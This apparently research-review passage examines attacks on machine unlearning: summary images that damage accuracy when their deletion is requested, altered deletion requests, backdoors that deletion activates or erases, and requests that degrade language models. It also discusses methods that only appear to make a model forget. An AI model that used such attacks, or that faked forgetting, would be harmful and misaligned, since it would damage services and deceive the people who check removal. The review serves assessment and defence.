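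Ma and colleagues also examined the first-order method, which pairs each deleted image with an altered copy, and measured how much alteration was needed. They trained one model with the images and one without, then changed each copy until the first model's loss on it matched the second model's loss on the original. Summary images needed considerably larger changes than ordinary ones, which makes them harder to unlearn by this method. Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring how difficult removal is as a warning sign. The result is weaker evidence about why accuracy falls, because a larger alteration probably also produces a larger parameter update, as one would expect if the method were removing too much.

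The test of a user working alone compared the loss on the deleted images in models that had and had not trained on them. The gap was larger for summary images than for ordinary ones. But these summaries showed plain digits, unlike the rest of the training set, so a model that had never trained on plain digits would have a higher loss on them whether or not training on them improved its performance on the test images.

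Finally, Ma and colleagues tested whether the images work against networks other than the one used to make them. They made summaries with three networks (a simple ConvNet, AlexNet, and ResNet18) and tried each set against all three. Every combination did substantial damage, and the choice of unlearning method mattered more than the pairing of networks. With negative gradient, for example, losses ranged from 31.4 to 40.8 points. Zhao and Bilen found similar transfer in ordinary training, where a summary made with a ConvNet brought a ConvNet to 65.2% and a ResNet18 to 57.0%.

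This supports the claim that an attacker does not need to know the operator's network, at least among image classifiers tested on CIFAR-10. The size of the damage is less certain. Deleting ConvNet-made images from a ResNet18 by negative gradient caused a drop of 19.6 points in the main experiment and more than 36 in the transfer experiment, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How amnesiac unlearning can subtract too much

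A one-parameter model is enough to show how removal can go too far. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Suppose the best value of the parameter is 10 and training starts at 0. Training alternates between two batches, A and B, each of which moves the parameter halfway from its current value to 10. Since both batches have the same effect, training on either one alone would be enough.

| Step | Batch | Parameter before | Change | Parameter after |
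|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 5 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | A | 7.5 | +1.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | B | 8.75 | +0.625 | 9.375 |

Each batch's changes shrink by a factor of four from one turn to the next. Over a long run, A's changes add up to $5/(1-\tfrac14)\approx 6.67$ and B's to $2.5/(1-\tfrac14)\approx 3.33$, for a total of 10.

Now someone asks to have A removed. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts A's logged changes and leaves the parameter at 3.33. Retraining on B alone takes it from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and eventually 10. The log is accurate, but B's changes were small only because A had already moved the parameter closer to 10. If B had gone first, B's logged changes would total 6.67, even though the data was the same.

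Graves and colleagues expect this dependence of later updates on earlier ones to matter little when few batches are involved. Summary images could make it matter more, because each one moves the parameters in a direction that would otherwise have come from many ordinary images.

Ma and colleagues kept summary and ordinary images in separate batches when they recorded the updates, but a normal training run would mix them. With batches of 32 images, 100 deleted images scattered at random through CIFAR-10 would fall into about 97 of the 1,563 batches (6%) in each pass. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to 1% of batches and dropped quickly beyond that. So in a mixed run, an honest request to delete 100 images might also visibly damage the model, and the difference in damage between honest and malicious requests could be smaller than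 in Ma and colleagues' test.

### Why gradient ascent overshoots

The negative gradient method, which uses gradient ascent, goes wrong in another way. The ascent should stop when the loss on a deleted image reaches the value it would have under a retrained model, but that value differs from image to image and nobody knows it without retraining. The loss therefore ends up too low on some images and too high on others. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "missing targets" problem.

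For ordinary images the right target is often quite close to the starting point. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that if the deleted set $F$ is a random sample, a retrained model's accuracy on it will be close to its accuracy on test data:

$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{Acc}_F|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

With 100 deleted images, the chance of a difference of 20 points or more is below 0.07%. A method that drives accuracy on the deleted images towards zero therefore makes the model less like the retrained one. The bound does not cover summary images, because they are not a random sample. A retrained model would probably still recognise many of them, since they resemble the average of each class.

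Ma and colleagues' procedure made overshooting likely. They tuned each method on ordinary images to remove data as thoroughly as possible while leaving accuracy largely intact, then applied the same settings to summary images. An operator might well do the same, because it would have only ordinary requests to tune on. When Ma and colleagues ran several rounds of unlearning in a row, the damage from summary images grew to more than 40 points. A method approaching the retrained model would level off near that model's accuracy, because the retrained model stays the same regardless of the number of rounds.

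Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a small example of how ascent can affect data that should stay. Points lie on a line in four clusters: five negative points at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. Their model's best boundary classifies every point correctly except the one at 3. Someone then asks to delete two of the four points at 4.

Retraining keeps the same boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. A method that combines gradient ascent on the deleted points with gradient descent on the rest produces a different boundary. The two deleted points at 4 and the two remaining points there push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. The method then fits its boundary to the other ten points and misclassifies both remaining points at 4. More training on the retained data may not fix this, because the model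 can be stuck in a different local minimum.

How far the damage spreads depends on what the deleted example resembles. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$ in linear regression. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$ is, apart from a small remainder,

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

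where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $c$ does not depend on $x_q$, and the angle brackets measure how far the two examples point in the same direction. An example with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much as one with an overlap of 0.3. They saw the same pattern after deleting the digit 9 from a model trained on MNIST, where the classes closest to 9 lost the most accuracy.

Removing an unusual photograph should do little harm elsewhere because it has few close neighbours. A summary image lies near the centre of its class, according to Ma and colleagues, so it overlaps with much of that class. Together, the two findings give a plausible reason why removing 100 images can damage predictions on thousands, although neither paper tests the combination.

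Experiments on real images support the same conclusion. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues applied gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retained data, to a set of CIFAR-10 images with especially strong influence on the model's predictions. None of the many settings they tried showed any sign of successful unlearning. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

Their criticism explicitly excludes methods based on influence functions, which include the second-order update. That update also did serious damage in Ma and colleagues' tests, and the cause is less clear. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so a large Newton step may move the model to a point where the quadratic approximation no longer holds. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the damage from summary images.

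### Information that the method lacks

Better tuning might reduce overshooting, but some methods lack the information to find the right answer. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the data to delete. A model might, for example, store only the position of the leftmost positive example. If that example is at 3 in two training sets, both sets produce the same model, even if the next positive example is at 4 in one and at 90 in the other. Retraining without the example at 3 would give 4 for the first set and 90 for the second, but a method that has only the model and the deletion request must treat both cases alike.

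They prove that for a standard linear classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, no useful method of this kind can offer a single finite guarantee that holds for all datasets and requests. Avoiding this limit requires keeping more information, either in the model or alongside it. Negative gradient uses only the model and the deleted data, and so does the first-order update once it has its altered copies. The proof does not cover amnesiac unlearning because that method uses training logs. But as the one-parameter example shows, the operator cannot tell from a log of past changes what the other batches would have done.

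*Confess What You Know* (2026) examines requests for language models to forget text they never memorised. Gradient ascent on such text erased nothing and caused most of the damage to the models' other abilities. Summary images differ because the model did train on them, but retraining without them changes accuracy so little that removing them can also achieve little. A strong update therefore mostly affects everything else the model learned.

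Two of these papers propose ways to supply the missing target. Georgiev and colleagues predict how a model's outputs depend on its training examples, use this to estimate what a retrained model would output, and then adjust the existing model to match. Dolgova and Stich train a small network on retained images similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as the target. Both approaches came closer to retraining than the methods they were compared with, but apparently no one has published a test of either on summary images.

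Both also reuse retained data, which Ma and colleagues' scenario rules out. An operator could allow a little further training on those data as a repair, but Dolgova and Stich show that, for one common method, this can restore the right predictions on the retained images while leaving errors on similar new ones. An operator should therefore check a repaired model on images it did not use for the repair.

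## Measuring what knowledge of the training data is worth to the attacker

The value of the developer's data to the user is the extra damage the user can do with the whole training set rather than only the part they could get elsewhere. Only Ma and colleagues appear to have measured this directly. For each of four public image datasets, they made 100 summary images from the share of the training set that the attacker was assumed to know, and trained a ResNet18 classifier on data that included them. They then deleted the images with each of the four unlearning methods and recorded accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, the 100 images, ten per class, made up 0.2% of the training set.

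### The baseline

Ma and colleagues calculate the loss by comparing accuracy after deleting summary images with accuracy after deleting the same number of ordinary training images, not with accuracy before deletion. For the first-order method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.30% after deleting 100 ordinary images and 67.36% after deleting 100 summary images, a loss of 21.9 points. Accuracy before any deletion was 89.52%, so in this case measuring from there would give nearly the same loss, 22.2 points.

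The two figures can also differ a lot. Amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy from 64.38% to 47.38% when the deleted images were ordinary and to 3.17% when they were summaries. The reported loss is the 44.2-point difference between those two results, which is the right figure for judging what the attacker's preparation achieved. People using the service would see the full drop of 61.2 points, so that figure is better for judging how bad the service could get.

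### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the loss in percentage points for each level of dataset knowledge. The 100% column is the case where the developer colludes.

| Unlearning method | 2% known | 5% known | 10% known | 100% known | Added from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 14.1 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
| Second-order | 12.3 | 17.0 | 25.2 | 32.1 | 6.9 |
| Negative gradient | 11.4 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
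| Amnesiac | 76.6 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | −0.2 |

An attacker who already knows a tenth of the training data gains almost nothing from the developer's copy of the rest under the first-order and negative gradient methods, but gains about seven points under the second-order method.

The amnesiac row can't be used to measure the value of knowledge, because the attack had already reduced the model to guessing at the lowest level of knowledge. Accuracy after the malicious deletion was between 10.0% and 10.3% in all four tests, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The differences along the row come almost entirely from the ordinary deletions, after which accuracy varied between 84.4% and 86.9%. Knowledge might have made a difference in a test with fewer deleted images.

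The answer also depends on what the user could get without the developer. Let $L(k)$ be the loss when the attacker knows a share $k$ of the training set, and $k_0$ the largest share the user could get from other sources. The developer is then worth

$$V = L(1) - L(k_0)$$

$V$ for the second-order method is 6.9 points when $k_0$ = 10% and 19.8 points when $k_0$ = 2%. At 2%, it is 7.8 points for the first-order method and 8.2 for the negative gradient method. The last column of the table therefore applies best to a service with a few large contributors, and probably understates what a corrupt developer could add where every contribution is small.

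An attacker who knew only 2% of the data could still cause a drop of more than 11 points under every method. Even if an operator could prevent every leak from its developer, a smaller coalition could still abuse its unlearning method.

### The other datasets

Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack has "a similar effect" with 10% of the data as with all of it. The table below shows the loss at 10% and 100% for the three other datasets.

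| Dataset | First-order | Second-order | Negative gradient | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.6 → 38.8 | 43.9 → 47.3 | 20.3 → 23.0 | 52.2 → 54.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.1 → 28.6 | 28.0 → 30.9 | 38.9 → 44.5 | 43.2 → 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7 → 27.4 | 18.3 → 21.5 | 20.0 → 21.7 | 44.0 → 44.2 |

Their conclusion is mostly right. Full knowledge added less than four points in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, counting CIFAR-10. But with the first-order method, it added 14.2 points on MNIST and 12.6 on Fashion-MNIST, the two simplest datasets. An assessor also cannot tell from the method alone how much the developer would help the attacker. The second-order method had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 and one of the smaller ones on MNIST, while the reverse was true of the first-order method.

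Some of this is probably noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the second-order loss was 22.2 points with 1% of the data, 14.1 with 5% and 28.0 with 10%. I can't easily see why knowing more of the data would weaken an attack by eight points, so that dip looks like chance, which could also explain the seven-point gain on CIFAR-10. Still, full knowledge gave the larger loss in 15 of the 16 combinations. They aren't independent, since the four methods probably started from the same trained model on each dataset, but I would be surprised if full knowledge gave no advantage.

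 One possible reason for the small gains is that a summary only has to match the average features of each class, and a modest sample estimates an average well. If an attacker sees $n$ randomly chosen images of a class, a share $f$ of the whole, the sample average of a feature typically misses the true class average by

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the feature's standard deviation within the class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The error is about $0.10s$ with 2% of them and $0.04s$ with 10%, so the remaining 90% can remove only a small error. This explanation doesn't fit all the results. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so a tenth of the data leaves an error of about $0.13s$, and yet full knowledge added less there than it did for the first-order method on MNIST.

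The formula also assumes a random sample. Images from one colluding hospital would all come from the same equipment and patient population, so a tenth of the data from a single source might help the attacker much less than a random tenth. Ma and colleagues report the size of each share but not how they chose the images in it.

### A user with no access to the data

For the attacker working alone, Ma and colleagues summarised related public datasets: MNIST to attack a model trained on MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds), and CIFAR-10 to attack a model trained on matching classes from Tiny-ImageNet, such as cats, dogs and cars. The losses, again compared with ordinary deletion, were:

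| Target and share deleted | First-order | Second-order | Negative gradient | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M, 0.33% | 24.9 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 11.6 |
| MNIST-M, 0.50% | 29.9 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| MNIST-M, 0.66% | 36.7 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet classes, 1% | 5.3 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 22.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet classes, 2% | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 16.0 |

Subtracting these losses from the full-knowledge losses would not measure the value of knowledge, because the attacks also differed in deletion size and task. Under negative gradient, the MNIST-M model lost 23.7 points after the lone user's smallest deletion, while the MNIST model lost 23.0 to the attacker with full knowledge of MNIST. The difference would imply that knowledge made the attack slightly weaker, but the lone user deleted 200 images instead of 100, and from a model with a harder task. Doubling the deletion on MNIST-M roughly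 doubled the negative gradient loss, so the number of images alone could hide any effect of knowledge.

The Tiny-ImageNet figures are also imprecise. Every accuracy is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 300 images. With that many images, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about five points, which is as large as some of the losses in the table.

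These tests show that a user can do damage without any of the training data, at least on MNIST-M. To measure how much more damage the user could do with the developer's help, the researchers could have kept MNIST-M as the target and made 200 images from each of three sources: MNIST, a tenth of MNIST-M, and all of MNIST-M.

*Unlearn and Burn* comes closer to such a comparison, though its attacker can query the model's loss and alter images before requesting their deletion. On CIFAR-10, ten altered training images reduced accuracy on the retained data by about 40 points. Ten altered images from CIFAR-100, which were never in the training set, reduced it by 31, and ten that started as random pixels reduced it by 67. That attacker needed training data only to pass a check on the request, which would probably catch images from outside the training set. Ma and colleagues' attacker cannot query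 the model and has to rely on the training data to do the damage.

### How much weight the figures can bear

All the direct evidence comes from one 2024 preprint. The tests that varied the attacker's knowledge of the training data used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, one network and four uncertified unlearning methods, with no further training to repair the model. Each result is a single number with no margin of error.

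The missing error margins matter because the differences being measured are small. The unexplained gap between the preprint's two negative gradient results on CIFAR-10, described in the previous section, is almost ten times the 1.7 points that full knowledge added under the same method. Some baselines also appear to be shared between knowledge levels. At both 10% and 100% knowledge, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 89.52% before deletion and 86.01% after ordinary amnesiac deletion, although the two models should have trained on different summary images.

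The abstract gives the drop in accuracy as "up to 50%", but the CIFAR-10 results include a loss of 76 points. That loss occurred with amnesiac unlearning, which left the model guessing. Among the other methods, the largest loss under full knowledge was 47.3 points, on MNIST. These are worst-case figures and not good estimates of what collusion adds.

### Later tests and larger models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the knowledge experiment. The nearest later test is *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which studies graph neural networks, models that make predictions about linked items such as accounts in a social network. Its attacker also contributes data before training and later asks for their deletion, and knows neither the model nor its outputs. The paper reports significant losses of accuracy across several datasets and unlearning methods. These results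 support the general pattern of contributing data and then deleting them, but they don't measure how much knowledge of the training data helps, because the attacker always has the whole training graph and the added accounts are designed to cause harm when removed. The paper also points out that outsiders can often collect such graphs through public interfaces. Where they can, a user would have little reason to pay the developer.

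*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* tests a larger image network, ResNet-50, but without summary images. Its results are mainly useful for showing why an assessment needs ordinary deletions as a baseline. The researchers deleted 25 ordinary pictures of deer from a CIFAR-10 model and repeated the deletion five times. Accuracy averaged 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, under a method that adds noise to the parameters. It averaged 80.3% and hardly varied under a method similar to the second-order update. A model retrained without the pictures reached 91.0%. Without the ordinary-deletion baseline, an assessor could easily have blamed an attacker for losses that any honest request would have caused.

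Research on language models has studied other questions. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews attacks in which a deletion request links common, harmless words to the material to be forgotten, so that the model gets worse in general. *FIT to Forget* (2026) assumes an attacker who sends a rapid burst of requests and needs no inside knowledge. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes requests meant to change a model's reasoning and final answers together. None of these papers measures how damage changes with the share of training data the attacker has seen, so there is no basis for applying the CIFAR-10 percentages to a language model.

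### Running the comparison on a real service

An assessor can run a better-controlled version of the experiment on a copy of the service's own model. Only the source of the deleted images should change. The network, the training procedure, the number of deleted images per class, and the unlearning method and its settings should stay the same, except in the last row, where retraining replaces the unlearning method. If the service normally repairs its model after a deletion, the test should include that step.

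| Images to delete | How to remove them | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training images, several random sets | The service's method | The cost of an honest request |
| Summaries of related public data | The service's method | A user working alone |
| Summaries of the share $k_0$ | The service's method | The largest coalition without the developer |
| Summaries of the full training set | The service's method | Collusion with the developer |
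| Summaries of the full training set | Full retraining | The loss from no longer having the data |

$V$ is the accuracy in the third row minus the accuracy in the fourth, provided that both start from equally accurate models. The number of deleted images should be plausible for a contributor to have sent, and small enough that accuracy stays well above guessing. Otherwise the test will repeat the problem with amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10.

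The first row needs more than one random set of ordinary images, because a single set that happened to do unusual damage could make a malicious request look harmless by comparison. *Unlearn and Burn* tried 3,000 random selections of ten valid CIFAR-10 images. After a typical deletion the model misclassified 3.8% of the retained images, and after the worst one it misclassified 30.9%.

The assessor also has to repeat the whole comparison on several trained models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show that running the unlearning method many times on one trained model cannot replace this. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

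$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance from differences between trained models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance from chance in the unlearning. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. If a method always gives the same result from the same model, extra runs do not reduce the variance.

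The number of models needed varies widely between methods. In tests with ResNet-18, Lanyon and colleagues estimated that measuring accuracy on the retained data to within one percentage point would take about 360 trained models for one method and only one for another. Neither method is among Ma and colleagues' four, so an assessor would need a small pilot to estimate how much results vary between trained models.

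Suppose the pilot finds a standard deviation of four points between trained models. Comparing two levels of knowledge doubles the variance, because each level has its own set of models. With five models per level, the 95% margin on the difference is $1.96\times4\times\sqrt{2/5}\approx5$ points. That might be enough to detect a gain of seven points, but not one or two. Narrowing the margin to two points would take 31 models per level.

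A design that requires less training puts all the sets of summary images into one training set and deletes each set from a separate copy of the finished model. Every comparison then starts from the same model, which removes much of the variation between training runs. But that model has trained on several sets of summaries at once, which no single attacker would have supplied, so it would be sensible to confirm any large difference with separately trained models.

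## Comparing collusion with attacks by a user or a developer alone

A user has reason to pay for the developer's data only if no cheaper attack would do the same damage. Cheaper attacks exist, and some do more damage. To compare these attacks with collusion, an assessor needs to know who has to cooperate, what the attacker must know about the data, the model and the unlearning method, when the attacker has to act, whether the deletion request matches the recorded training data, and what damage follows.

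The attacks differ most clearly in timing. Liu and colleagues call an attack direct if it happens entirely in the unlearning phase, and preconditioned if it needs preparation before that phase. The collusion that Ma and colleagues describe is preconditioned, whereas a direct attack remains possible as long as the operator accepts unlearning requests.

### Deleting altered versions of real contributions

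*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a user who contributed ordinary images but uploads altered versions when asking for their deletion. Like any customer, this user can send images to the model and read its class probabilities, but has nobody else's data and does not know the network. The server handling the request has a test set but no training data, so it can't compare the uploads with the originals and unlearns whatever it receives.

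Their simplest alteration mixes each picture with one from another class. Unlearning 2,000 pictures of aeroplanes with cats mixed in lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 points more than an honest request did. The same trick had no effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. A more effective alteration makes small changes, hard to see, that move a picture towards the model's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another. Accuracy on all test images was:

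| Dataset and number of images deleted | Before deletion | Honest request | Moved close to the boundary | Moved just across it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 79.8% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 79.8% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10, 200 | 56.6% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

When the request covered 400 CIFAR-10 pictures, nearly all the damage fell on the aeroplane class. Accuracy on aeroplanes was about 29.5%, compared with 81.7% after an honest request. Averaged over ten equal classes, that difference accounts for 5.2 of the 5.8 points lost overall. The user could also partly control which wrong label the model gave. Before any deletion, the model correctly labelled 878 test aeroplanes. After a request to delete 2,000 pictures, aimed at the cat class, it labelled 378 of those aeroplanes as cats, compared with 5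 after an honest request.

Hu and colleagues argue that pictures near the boundary carry the most information, whereas Ma and colleagues attribute the damage from their attack to images near the centre of a class. The last-layer gradient $(p_k-y_k)f$ from the earlier section suggests how these seemingly conflicting explanations could both hold. If the model gives a picture's correct class a probability of 0.99, the factor $p_k-y_k$ for that class has size 0.01. At a boundary between two classes it is about 0.5, so unlearning the altered picture moves that class's last-layer weights roughly fifty times as far. A summary image probably does its damage through $f$ instead, because its features overlap with those of the whole class.

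Both papers tested the first-order method on CIFAR-10. Deleting 100 summary images lowered accuracy by 21.9 points, while deleting 400 altered aeroplane images lowered it by 5.8. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings differed (on a ResNet, deleting the altered aeroplane images lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points), but it suggests that preparing images before training does more damage per deleted image than altering them afterwards.

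### Asking to delete data that were never there

The attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* does far more damage, but under assumptions that favour the attacker more. When the attacker knew the model's parameters, ten altered images lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data by 90.7 points on average. On ImageNet, ten images lowered accuracy by 32.0 points and fifty lowered it by 94.8. *Unlearn and Burn* also proves that, in a simplified linear setting, slightly altered examples can make the unlearned model misclassify every retained example.

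When the attacker lacked the model's parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 39.0 points with ten images and 11.9 with a hundred. Even this attacker's search depends on knowing the loss on retained data after a trial unlearning of each candidate request, which an ordinary customer would not see. The 8.5% test accuracy that the abstract gives for this version of the attack on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the tables, where the largest drop on test data is 38 points.

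The researchers then tested attackers who knew less. A request designed for one of three unlearning methods still lowered accuracy by 91 to 94 points when the operator used another of the three. But all three are variants of gradient ascent, so the result is weak evidence about amnesiac unlearning or the second-order update. To simulate an attacker without access to the model, they prepared requests on a substitute ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10 and applied them to the target. Requests of ten images lowered accuracy by 48.4 points on average, twenty by 29.4 and a hundred by only 3.6.

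That substitute matters for collusion because the researchers trained it on the same public dataset as the target, and in a real service a colluding developer could supply the training data. With ten images, attacks using the substitute even did more damage than attacks using trial results from the real model. A developer that kept a copy of the parameters could help an attacker still more. Going by the CIFAR-10 averages, having the parameters instead of only trial results would add about 52 points to an attack with ten images and 80 to one with a hundred. A developer that sells the model could therefore be much more dangerous than the one Ma and colleagues consider, which sells data.

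All of this depends on the operator accepting altered images, which a cryptographic hash check with an honest table would reject.

The parameters could also help with truthful requests. *Unlearn and Burn* showed that deleting some sets of ten genuine training images does much more harm than deleting others. A developer with a copy of the model could work out which of a group's own images would be most harmful to delete. The group could then attack without synthetic images, provided it had the right to have those images deleted.

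### Requests that expose hidden behaviour

A deletion request can also activate a backdoor. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a contributor whose data plant a backdoor that stays mostly inactive until the contributor has some of those data deleted. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four types of trigger, the backdoor worked on 17.9% of triggered images before the request and 99.3% after it. On three other datasets, the averages were 6.6% to 11.6% before and 93.8% to 96.5% after. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only that accuracy would probably not notice the backdoor.

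These results came from exact unlearning with a simple version of SISA. Retraining should prevent most of the accuracy loss from summary images, but it offers no protection here because the retrained model correctly reflects the remaining data, which include the attacker's.

The contributor in *ReVeil* needs no access to the model and no data from anyone else, so a developer's copy of the training set would not help. The developer could still help by accepting data that an intake check would otherwise reject, although the hidden backdoor evaded the three detection methods that Alam and colleagues tried.

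In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) achieve a similar effect by deleting only unaltered images. They report a success rate more than 32% higher than that of an earlier attack of this type. It is less clear how much the attacker must know, because the attacker in their formal threat model has the clean training set, while a later passage describes someone who controls one source and has only part of the data. A user would have a reason to approach the developer if the attack requires the full set, but a large contributor could act alone if part of it is enough.

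The wording also leaves open whether every image in the request would pass a strict hash check. An unaltered image matches the table only if that exact version was in the training set, and the attack involves altered versions of some of the same images.

### What a developer or operator can do alone

An operator can avoid the work of unlearning by leaving the model unchanged and reporting that the removal is complete. This requires no partner, preparation or special knowledge. The model keeps its accuracy, but the person who made an honest request is harmed. A developer can do the same only if it carries out deletions itself, and in Ma and colleagues' setup it does not.

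Partial removal is harder to recognise, because it can look like success. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods for language models suppress sensitive outputs while the model's internal representations retain the knowledge. The paper does not study dishonest operators, but one could knowingly choose such a method because it is cheap. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* cites work by Shang and colleagues in which a model appears to have forgotten something but recovers it when a trigger is present. Such a model would pass a test that lacks the trigger. Incompetence and deceit can look the same from the outside, so an assessor should judge the result of the removal and not try to infer the motive. A later section covers the tests.

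Unlearning can also remove evidence of an attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that the attacker can use and then have erased through a deletion request. On CIFAR-10, the request covered 250 images, a tenth of those the attacker had tampered with. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 98% to between 0.1% and 25%, depending on the unlearning method and on which method the attacker had prepared for. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 3 to 11 percentage points, which might prompt an investigation.

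The attacker in Song and colleagues' experiments is a contributor with no control over training. A dishonest developer could tamper more easily, but after handing over the model it would need someone with the right to request a deletion. This reverses the usual reason for collusion, which in Ma and colleagues' scenario is that the user needs the developer's data. No experiment has tested tampering by a developer combined with a deletion request from a user. An operator that keeps the old version of the model could still examine it after the backdoor is gone from the new one.

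### Requests to language models

Deletion requests for a language model often include the text to be forgotten, which lets the user influence the update. *From Anchors to Supervision* describes an attack from Ren and colleagues (2025) that uses this text to tie common, harmless words to the forgetting behaviour. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) suggests why it might work. Some unlearned models give wrong answers to ordinary questions that contain words from the forgotten text, because unlearning has in effect turned those words into backdoor triggers. If the forgotten text is full of common words, many ordinary questions could set off the failure. The user needs to write the text but doesn't need a copy of the training data.

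*From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that users name only the person or thing to forget and leave the provider to work out what to remove. This would prevent users from supplying harmful text, but it would not stop the attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, because its requests consist of names.

That attack exploits overlap between a model's internal representations of different things. The attacker finds items whose representations overlap with a target's, then asks the provider to remove them. The items need not seem related to the target, so a reviewer might see nothing odd in the request. In one example, the target was Nintendo, and after the removals the model answered a question about the company by repeating the word "known".

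The researchers tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, using two unlearning methods and three sets of targets. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the score on targets fell by 0.331 and the score on unrelated items by 0.082. When the researchers requested the same number of randomly chosen items instead, the drops were 0.052 and 0.027. The number of requests therefore does not explain the difference, but the random requests may also have caused less forgetting of the requested items.

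These experiments also give a rough estimate of how much a corrupt developer could add by leaking the model's internals. On the Qwen model, an attacker who could read the internals lowered the target score by an average of 0.24. An attacker who instead chose the items using a public model from the same family lowered it by 0.22 with a larger model and by 0.12 with a smaller one. The developer's help would add very little where a good public relative of the model exists, but it could matter more for a proprietary model without one.

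Getting the right to make the requests may be a more serious obstacle for the attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker could choose from 100,000 items, far more than one person would normally have the right to remove. With 10,000 to choose from, the attacker still found suitable items for 273 of the medical targets, compared with 1,069 from the full pool. If a service let people request removal only of information about themselves, most attackers would have just one item to choose from. The useful accomplices would then be other people with removal rights, whom the developer could not replace.

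Ma and colleagues' attack would be difficult to carry over to a large model's main training run. Their CIFAR-10 images made up 0.2% of the training set. The same share of a trillion-word collection is two billion words, which no ordinary contributor could supply unnoticed. The attack is more plausible in fine-tuning, where a company adapts an existing model with a much smaller set of its own data and an outside contractor may handle all of it. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* studies fine-tuned models, and its attack includes choosing which data to have forgotten. A developer's copy of the fine-tuning data might help with that choice. No published attack on a language model has tested condensed text that a user contributes and later withdraws, so we can only guess how much collusion would help there.

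### The attacks side by side

The damage figures below show what each attack can do, but they cannot be used to rank the attacks because they come from different datasets, models and measures.

| Attack | Who must cooperate | What the attacker must know | When the attacker acts | Does the request match the records? | Damage in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary images, with the developer's data | User and developer | All training data; nothing about the model or method | Before training and at deletion | Yes | 20 to 76 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
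| Summary images, without it | User | Related public data | Before training and at deletion | Yes | 5 to 47 points on two other datasets |
| Small changes to real contributions | User | Own data and the model's class probabilities | At deletion | No | Up to 17 points |
| Images made or altered to do maximum harm | User | Parameters, trial results or a good substitute model | At deletion | No | Up to 97 points on retained data |
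| Exposing a hidden backdoor | User | Own data in one version; possibly more in another | Before training and at deletion | Yes, at least in one version | Backdoor works on 94% to 99% of triggered images |
| Erasing a backdoor after use | User | Own data and a similar model | Before training and at deletion | Yes | Evidence largely gone; 3 to 11 points of accuracy |
| Skipped or partial removal | Operator, or a developer that handles deletions | Nothing extra | At deletion | Yes; the request is honest | Deleted data still affect the model |
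| Removing overlapping items from a language model | User | Internals or a related public model | At deletion | Valid request; no check against training records | Score on targets down by 0.33 out of 1 |

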